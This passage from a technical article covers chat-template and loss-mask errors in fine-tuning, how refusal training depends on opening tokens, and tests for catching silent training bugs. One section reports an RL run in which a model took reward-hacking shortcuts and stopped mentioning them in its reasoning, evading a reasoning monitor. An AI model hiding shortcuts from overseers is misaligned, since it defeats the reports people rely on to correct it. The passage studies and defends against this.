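The loss therefore acts almost like a mask on the second to fifth tokens once the model has changed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on three harmless datasets and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The original model did so 1.5% of the time.

| Training data | Ordinary loss | First five tokens constrained |
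|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Grade-school maths | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The constrained models did almost as well on summaries and queries, but their maths accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint made little difference to Gemma's safety, because ordinary fine-tuning had barely reduced it.

For Llama, most of the damage seems to have come through the opening tokens. A mask error that drops the first five tokens of each response from the loss could therefore have opposite effects on different data. It removes the most useful part of the safety training when the responses are refusals, but it might help preserve the model's existing refusals when the responses are harmless answers. This is an inference, and a mask would be less reliable than the constraint, because a masked token has no loss and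 its probability can drift as training on other tokens changes the weights.

### Where the opening matters less

Later work supports the idea that refusal depends on a small number of tokens, but those tokens aren't always the first five. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also compares each chat model with its base version on the chat model's own replies to harmful requests, and identifies a small set of "safety tokens" on which the two differ most. It isn't fully independent evidence, because its comparison is so similar to the earlier one.

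*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before it decides whether to answer. The training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the token that states the decision. After that token, the predictions of the trained and untrained models gradually converged. In such a model, a mask that wrongly excludes the first five tokens would remove only the start of the assessment from the loss. A mask that wrongly excludes only the decision token would probably do more harm.

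The effect of safety training fades after the opening of a response, and the order of the training data also affects how much of it remains. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with the usual method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, even the usual method made a typical unsafe token at those positions about 27 times less probable.

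Qi and colleagues deepened the effect with what they call safety recovery examples. In half of these, the assistant's message starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. With h for the harmful start, the loss on such an example is

L = − log p(y | x, h)

so the model learns to refuse after the harmful start but doesn't learn to write that start. They trained Llama 2-Chat on 256 such examples together with ordinary instructions. The chat model then differed from the base model much more at later positions, while its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

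The usual response-only mask would be wrong here because it selects everything in the assistant's message, including the harmful start. With 50 harmful tokens and a 20-token refusal, 71% of the supervised tokens would be harmful, including the first five, which matter most. The developer would be using safety data to train the model to begin harmful answers. The mask has to take into account the purpose of each part of the text as well as its speaker.

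A model may also recognize harm at points where its behavior doesn't show it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted assistant-header tokens into the middle of replies and found that linear classifiers could separate harmful from harmless content using the model's internal state at those tokens. The signal grew stronger as the reply went on. This agrees with Leong and colleagues' finding that models process evidence of harm in the template tokens just before a reply. It also suggests that refusal examples may mostly have to connect a model's existing knowledge of harm to the first words of the reply, rather than teach it what harm is.

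### Learning to refuse from replies alone

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tests how much a model can learn without seeing any requests. Its method, Response Tuning, deletes the user's message from every training example, leaving only the assistant marker and the reply, and computes the loss on the reply as usual. This removes more than a correct mask does, because a correct mask keeps the request as context. The most similar error in this pipeline is a template that drops every user message.

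They trained base models on replies alone, using 1,000 from an ordinary instruction dataset and up to 500 refusals that explained why the assistant was declining. For comparison, they trained the same base models on the same replies paired with their requests. They then tested both versions on four sets of unsafe requests and used another model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the average refusal rates for the models trained on Alpaca data.

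| Base model | Replies only, no refusals | Replies only, 500 refusals | Paired with requests, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

After training on refusals without seeing the requests that prompted them, all four models refused more often, and they did so selectively. Mistral refused 49% of unsafe requests but only 12% of harmless ones with similar wording. Refusals made up a third of the training replies, so a model that learned only this frequency would have refused a third of both kinds. The models must have used something learned in pretraining to tell when a refusal was appropriate.

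Including the request in training still matters for most of the models. Compared with training on replies alone, training on requests paired with replies raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate by only 4 percentage points but doubled Gemma 2 2B's. The difference also varied with the dataset. On LIMA, Llama refused 85% of the time after training on replies alone and 77% after paired training. On Dolly, Mistral refused 39% of the time after training on replies alone and 87% after paired training.

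These results help separate two things a refusal example teaches. Training on the reply tokens makes refusal a likely answer, and having the request in context teaches the model when to refuse. All-token loss preserves both. An inverted mask removes both, because it trains the model only on the request's tokens and never on predicting a refusal from the request. We can't tell from Response Tuning what the late mask would do, because An and colleagues always trained on the opening words of the refusals.

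### Predictions that remain untested

Neither Qi and colleagues nor An and colleagues trained a model on refusals with a faulty mask. A direct test would take one base model and one mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, apply each of the five masks to the refusals, and repeat every run with several random seeds. It would measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, and how readily it writes a harmful request after an opening user header.

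The paired models in the Response Tuning experiment suggest the range of possible results. When trained on Alpaca data without refusals, Gemma 2 9B refused 32% of unsafe requests and Mistral refused 20%. With 500 refusals in the training data and a normal mask, the rates were 92% and 89%.

| Mask on the refusals | Predicted refusal rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 90% | measured by An and colleagues |
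| All-token | probably close to 90% | derived, since every refusal token still counts |
| First five reply tokens lost | somewhere between the extremes | derived from the formula and the test with supplied openings |
| Inverted | roughly 20–30%, but uncertain | derived, since no refusal token counts |
| All zero | about 20–30% | measured without refusals, not with masked ones |

The prediction for all-token loss is uncertain because training on the request also changes the model. Shi and colleagues found mixed results on truthfulness, toxicity and ethics, but they trained on general instruction data rather than collections of refusals, so their results don't resolve this uncertainty.

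The predictions also apply to base models. A chat model already refuses most harmful requests, so a faulty mask may at first leave its behavior unchanged. The harm would then depend on how much the rest of the fine-tuning weakened its tendency to refuse.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

A related problem can occur in reinforcement learning when the training signal reaches text that developers would rather not train, such as a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a run that put direct training pressure on the reasoning. It looks at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

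*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results of the run, which was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

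If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the ones the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while the ones it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop would then come partly from the model saying less about each shortcut. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, and mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused these mentions to disappear in the other run, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

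This problem differs from a supervised mask error in the direction of the training signal. In simplified form, the two methods change the weights along

- supervised fine-tuning: Σₜ mₜ · ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)
- reinforcement learning: Σₜ A · ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights and A says how much better or worse than expected the attempt scored. The mask value m is zero or one, so a supervised mask error can only fail to reinforce some text or reinforce the wrong text. All-token loss makes harmful requests more probable because they are in the data. A can be negative, in which case training makes the model's own words less probable.

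In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed before training starts. A faulty mask changes which parts of it the model imitates, but the model can't respond by producing different examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each attempt itself, and training favours attempts that score higher. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the score, training favours attempts that take the shortcut without mentioning it in the reasoning, which fits the results of Google's run. Correcting the loss mask wouldn't solve this if the score could still depend on the reasoning, because attempts that mention the shortcut would still score lower.

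## Tests that find these errors

A developer can find most template, token and mask errors before training by inspecting rows of training data, which doesn't require running the model. Other errors appear only in a trained model's replies, so finding them takes more work. The table lists the tests from the least work to the most.

| Test | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Print a real batch with its loss mask | unmasked prompts, masked replies, wrong markers | errors in rows nobody reads |
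| Assert the BOS count, the supervised end tokens and a non-empty mask | doubled BOS, missing end labels, empty masks | wrong markers, lost messages |
| Compare token IDs with the official template | wrong templates, stray spaces, missing tokens | wrong masks, faults in the data |
| Render the conversation one message at a time | templates that rewrite earlier turns | errors that are the same in every render |
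| Log the loss separately by role | supervised prompts, end tokens the model can't learn | errors in the serving software |
| Overfit a few examples and generate from them through the serving engine | missing headers, wrong stop tokens, unlearned tokens | information lost from the data |
| Talk to the model with unusual system messages | lost or ignored system messages | anything the tester doesn't try |

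### Checking one example

Verma recommends decoding one training example with its loss mask overlaid, which takes about thirty seconds and can save days. The example should come from the batch the trainer is about to use, because truncation and the collator can change a sequence after the template renders it. Printing each token on its own line, in quotation marks, makes spaces and line breaks visible.

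*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), which trains a model to write small text-processing programs, uses a training script with a dry run that prints the supervised tokens (the program and its end token) and the masked tokens (the prompt).

Nobody can read a whole dataset this way, so the developer also needs automated checks that run on every row. The following pseudocode combines the first three tests.

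```
function check(example):
    ids, mask = training_batch(example)     # code under test, padding removed
    reference = official_tokens(example)    # official template and tokenizer

    for t = 1 to length(ids):
        print t, ids[t], quoted(decode(ids[t])), mask[t]

    ends = number of positions where ids[t] = END and mask[t] = 1

    report an error if:
        length(mask) ≠ length(ids)
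        number of BOS tokens in ids ≠ expected_bos
        sum(mask) = 0
        ends ≠ number of replies to train on
        ids ≠ reference
```

`expected_bos` is one for Llama 3 and zero for Qwen. The program should use the attention mask, not the padding token's ID, to remove padding. The count of supervised end tokens is too low if the loss mask leaves out the end of a reply, and too high if the loss mask includes the user's messages and both speakers' messages end with the same token.

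Suppose the fourteen-token Qwen example goes through a faulty pipeline, where a hand-written template puts a space before "assistant" and the loss mask covers only the reply's content. The first seven rows are correct, and the rest are as follows.

| Position | Token | ID | Loss mask | Reference ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | turn-opening marker | 151644 | 0 | 151644 |
| 9 | " assistant" | 17847 | 0 | 77091 |
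| 10 | line break | 198 | 0 | 198 |
| 11 | "Hello" | 9707 | 1 | 9707 |
| 12 | " user" | 1196 | 1 | 1196 |
| 13 | end-of-turn marker | 151645 | 0 | 151645 |
| 14 | line break | 198 | 0 | 198 |

The first three conditions raise no error. Both lists have 14 entries, there are no BOS tokens, and the mask sums to 2. The fourth condition raises an error because `ends` is 0 and the example has one reply. The fifth raises an error because the IDs differ at position 9. If the developer tried to repair the mask by setting every value to one, the user's end token would also count, so `ends` would be 2 and the fourth condition would still raise an error.

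The developer should check the conditions on every row and print only a few rows. If an error affects 1% of rows, a random sample of 10 has a 10% chance of including an affected row. A sample needs about 300 rows for a 95% chance.

### Comparing with the official template

Chat Bricks makes two comparisons with the official template. The rendered text must match byte for byte, and the token IDs must match as well. Its test suite covers conversations with and without system messages, tools, several turns and an assistant header at the end. One test conversation isn't enough, because a template can be right for a simple exchange and wrong when a tool is involved.

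The second part is necessary because matching text doesn't guarantee matching tokens. In *Agentic RL*, Hugging Face explains that decoding a sequence and encoding the text again can produce different IDs.

The comparison itself can be wrong. If the official template writes a BOS token and the test then tokenizes the string with default settings, the reference gets two BOS tokens. A correct pipeline would fail this test, and one that doubles the BOS token would pass. Chat Bricks therefore turns off the tokenizer's automatic special tokens for the reference. Counting BOS tokens separately also protects against this mistake.

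Token IDs can match even when the loss mask is wrong. Chat Bricks also recommends decoding some of the supervised text and checking that its length is plausible, then repeating all the checks on a four-turn conversation with a tool call.

### Checking what happens when the conversation grows

Training code that renders a conversation in stages needs a prefix-preserving template. A test can render the first message, then the first two, and so on, and check that each result matches the start of the next. The test conversation should include a tool result and a later user message.

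Some libraries already include such a test. Hugging Face's TRL has the function `is_chat_template_prefix_preserving`, and NVIDIA's *formatting utils* lists a similar one for the training framework AutoModel. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a check that runs during reinforcement learning. The library tokenizes each new message separately, and after the model finishes an attempt, it compares the result with a tokenization of the whole conversation. If the two differ, it prints a warning and leaves the developer to decide whether the difference is intentional. That is sensible because some templates delete old reasoning on purpose.

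After every generation step, Poolside runs a check using a template setting that inserts the model's output verbatim into the assistant's messages. The check can find a missing line break between messages, but it probably can't find changes that the template would make to the assistant's own text with the setting off, such as different spacing in a tool call.

### Logging the loss by role

Calculating the loss separately for each group of tokens can reveal errors that the overall average hides. Useful groups are user text, tool results, template tokens, reply content and end tokens. Each group's loss uses the usual formula with its own mask. These masks should include tokens that the training mask leaves out, to show how well the model predicts them. The separate losses must not affect the gradient.

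When a model is trained only on responses, its loss on the user's words shouldn't fall steadily. Chatterjee and colleagues found that such training made models worse at predicting prompts, so a steady fall suggests that the loss mask includes the prompts. A persistently high loss on the end token suggests that its label is missing or its output row is frozen. The program has to use the original messages to decide which tokens belong to the user and which to the assistant, because if it relies on a faulty loss mask, the separate losses will be wrong too.

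Measuring the loss before the first training step can reveal other faults. Tran and Dang ran the untrained model in two independent programs and got a loss of 3.672389 from both. They recommend this comparison, which takes minutes, as the quickest useful step for anyone with a second implementation. But according to their record of the 17 faults, it didn't expose the most damaging one, the wrong chat template, which they found by comparing the rendered tokens.

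### Amazon's Plumbline

Plumbline, which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, makes the comparison with the official release on a much larger scale. Its data check runs every row of several test datasets through a framework's data pipeline, covering general chat, reasoning and questions about long documents. For each row, Plumbline builds a reference from the official template and tokenizer, and the row passes only if all its tokens and labels match that reference. The check needs no GPU and finishes before training begins.

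Plumbline also checks other parts of a training run:

- Lifecycle checks cover the data, loading and saving the model, the optimizer, and the exported model that people will use.
- Architecture checks run one training step under each supported setting and compare the gradients with those from the model's official implementation.
- Convergence checks train the full model, usually for 100 steps, to find crashes and instability.

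In September and October 2026, Amazon ran these checks on the frameworks AutoModel, Megatron-SWIFT and Miles. It tested four models on all three (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) and gpt-oss-20b on Miles only, for 13 combinations in total. The table groups the 61 problems by what went wrong. Its last three columns show how Plumbline first found each problem, with the lifecycle and architecture checks combined as "reference checks".

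| Problem | Total | Silent | Reference checks | Convergence checks | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the release | 12 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Layers fail under some settings | 14 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Failures depend on sequence length | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Optimizer updates are lost or wrong | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Resumed training differs from the saved state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
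| Conversion changes the model | 10 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **61** | **32** | **36** | **21** | **4** |

The reference checks found 29 of the 32 silent problems first, and the convergence checks found only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the convergence checks. A smooth short trial run is therefore poor evidence that the training is correct.

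The lifecycle checks found all 11 silent token and mask problems, mostly through the data check. The frameworks had rendered, tokenized or masked conversations differently from the official release, sometimes only in a single turn marker or reasoning block. One problem was the missing end-token label for GLM-5.3-Flash. The paper doesn't list the other ten, so we can't tell how many would have noticeably harmed a model.

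Amazon uses a coding agent to choose and run the checks, but the agent can't change the rules for passing them. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. By the time of the paper, 42 of the problems had been fixed or reported to the projects responsible. Amazon was the first to report eight of these.

The 61 problems are only the ones that Plumbline found. The paper gives no estimate of how many it missed.

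### Where the reference should come from

A comparison is useful only if the reference can be right when the training code is wrong. If the test builds its reference with the training pipeline's own function, the reference will match the training output even when that function is wrong.

The same problem can occur when the two sides share only some of their code. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework first supports a new model, all its settings use the same new code for that model. A developer who compares two settings may find no difference because both contain the error. Plumbline therefore takes its references for that code from the official release. If a framework runs the official implementation, even this comparison can't find an error in that implementation.

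Using one formatting function for both training and inference, as *Teacher-Free Self-Training* does, keeps their formats consistent. But a mistake in the function would affect both equally, so the developer still needs an outside reference to check that the function is correct.

Two separately written programs can also share a mistake. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers who worked independently made some of the same errors. Two people who write a template from the same misleading documentation could make the same mistake.

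### Injecting known faults

A test may report no errors because it is broken. For example, it might skip the faulty rows or compare a list with itself. To find out, the developer can introduce a known fault and see whether the test reports it. The table shows the results for the `check` function, with faults introduced into a correct version of the fourteen-token example.

| Injected change | Condition that should report an error |
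|---|---|
| None | none |
| Loss mask set to zero at row 13 | number of supervised end tokens |
| Loss mask set to one everywhere | number of supervised end tokens |
| Loss mask set to zero everywhere | empty mask and number of supervised end tokens |
| ID 77091 replaced with 17847 | comparison with the reference |
| Mask moved one place later | none, so the test misses it |

In the last row, the mask leaves out "Hello" and includes the final line break. The mask still contains one end token, so a person would notice the error only by reading the printed tokens. Plumbline's data check would catch it because the check also compares the labels.

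The row without a fault is needed too, because a test that always reports an error would catch every injected fault. Gwardys used a similar control to evaluate torchtest2. He injected 17 kinds of bugs into models and also made a change with no effect. A tool got credit for detecting a bug only if it raised no such alarm on the healthy model. An older set of checks raised an alarm on 64% of the faulty versions of 191 models, but the rate fell to 40% after he discounted alarms that also occurred on healthy models.

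Fault injection is especially important for checks that allow small numerical differences, because a limit that is too loose can hide a real error. When Plumbline recomputes an optimizer step, it also puts a fault into a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it catches that fault. For gradient comparisons, the limit is four times the measured noise. The largest difference in runs without a known defect was 3.44 times the noise, and the smallest in defective runs that failed the check was 4.35 times. Because this gap is narrow, the limit may need adjusting for new models.

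Tran and Dang used development records to work out which test found each fault, so the order in which they found and fixed the faults may have affected the results. They think the most valuable next step is to reinject each fault and run every test on it.

### Tools that check the computation

Some tools check the calculations for silent errors but assume the training data is correct. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for training split across several GPUs. The tool gives the same input to the distributed program and to a simpler program on one GPU, then compares the two models' internal values. A later version, nnTrace, appeared at NeurIPS 2026.

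The one-GPU and distributed programs never agree exactly, because they do the calculations in different orders, which changes the rounding. To estimate the normal difference, TTrace runs the one-GPU program twice, the second time with a tiny random change to the input. It reports an error when the distributed program's results differ from the one-GPU program's by much more than that.

TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and its associated software. It detected one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, while the loss curves took 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to separate by 3%.

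TTrace can't find a template or loss-mask error in the data. If the two programs it compares receive the same wrong tokens and labels, they should compute the same wrong update. TTrace can find some errors in how a program uses the labels. Two of the known bugs scaled the loss incorrectly when the work was split across GPUs.

torchtest2 needs no second program. It runs 18 checks on a model and one batch, usually in about a second. They test, for example, whether every trainable part of the model receives a gradient and whether one example's output depends on the others in the batch. It detected 78% of the injected bugs in the 191 models, which had played no part in its development. It also found a real bug in a published image model, whose predictions for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch.

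Like TTrace, torchtest2 assumes that the batch is correct. Gwardys also examined 18 silent training errors that the developers of another tool had published, and judged that torchtest2 could catch only 3 of them. Most of the others were in distributed training, compilers or the code around the model.

torchtest2 could miss untrained special tokens. It checks whether each trainable table changes after a training step, so a table can pass even if one token's row stays the same. If LoRA leaves the whole table frozen, the check doesn't apply because the table isn't trainable.

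### When the official template is the problem

An official release can contain errors. Phi-4's original tokenizer declared the wrong EOS token, so a pipeline that copied it would have matched the official files despite the error. Microsoft's correction removed a stop token that the model sometimes needed. A developer should therefore record which version of the template and tokenizer the test used, and rerun the test when either changes.

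A template that is right for serving a model can also be wrong for training it. Qwen3's official template deletes reasoning from earlier turns, so training data rendered with it would pass a comparison of token IDs with the official template's output, even though most of the reasoning was missing. TRL's training template keeps the reasoning and would fail the same comparison. A mismatch with the official template is a reason to investigate, but the developer may decide to keep it.

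Comparing tokens also can't find information lost before the template ran. In SmolLM3's training data, both sides of the comparison would have received an example without its system prompt, and both would have inserted the same default. The test should start from the original dataset and check that the text of every message appears in the decoded training example, with exceptions for text that the template removes on purpose.

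### Testing the trained model

Some problems can be found only with a trained model, because even perfect training data doesn't guarantee that the model learned the intended behavior. It may have seen too few examples, or LoRA may have left an important output row frozen. The serving software can also change the prompt later.

A small experiment can test the whole path from dataset to reply. The developer trains a temporary copy of the model on about eight examples until it has memorized the replies, then loads it into the production serving engine and sends it the same conversations. The developer should send them as lists of messages, because the rendered training text would bypass the serving template. The model should reproduce each reply and then stop.

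This test should use greedy decoding. If the average loss is 0.01 per token, the probability of sampling a 200-token reply exactly is e⁻², or about 14%, even though the model has learned it well. Greedy decoding reproduces the reply as long as the correct token is the most probable at each step.

A test that overfits a model to one batch also needs to generate the replies, because template and mask errors usually don't stop the loss from falling. Gwardys found that checking whether a model could overfit one batch detected only 22% of the injected bugs, because many of them don't stop the loss from falling either. Generating the replies can reveal these errors. A model trained with its end token masked may repeat its reply correctly and then keep writing, and a missing assistant header may prevent the reply from starting properly.

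For a model that uses tools, the serving engine must also recognize the tool calls. Verma recommends sending at least one real request through the complete system before release. The engine needs the template used in training and a parser for the same tool-call format, and LoRA adapters must be merged into the model's weights. A mismatch can prevent the server from carrying out reasonable tool calls.

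A model can still produce a memorized reply when a small part of the prompt is wrong, so this experiment may miss subtle format errors. It also can't detect a missing system message if the model can produce the right reply from the user's question alone.

For that, someone has to talk to the fully trained model, which is how Hugging Face noticed SmolLM3's bug. The tester should use the system message to request something the model wouldn't normally do, such as answering as a pirate or ending every reply with a particular word. An instruction to be helpful is a poor test, because the model would probably behave the same way without it. The tester should ask the same questions with different system messages and with none, then continue for several turns to see whether the behavior lasts.

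If the model ignores an instruction in the system message, the tester can move it into the user's message. If the model then follows it, the model may have been trained without system messages, or the serving engine may be dropping them. Printing the exact prompt that the model receives can show whether the system message is missing.

A few successful conversations don't rule out occasional failures. If a model follows the system message in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 trials without a failure.
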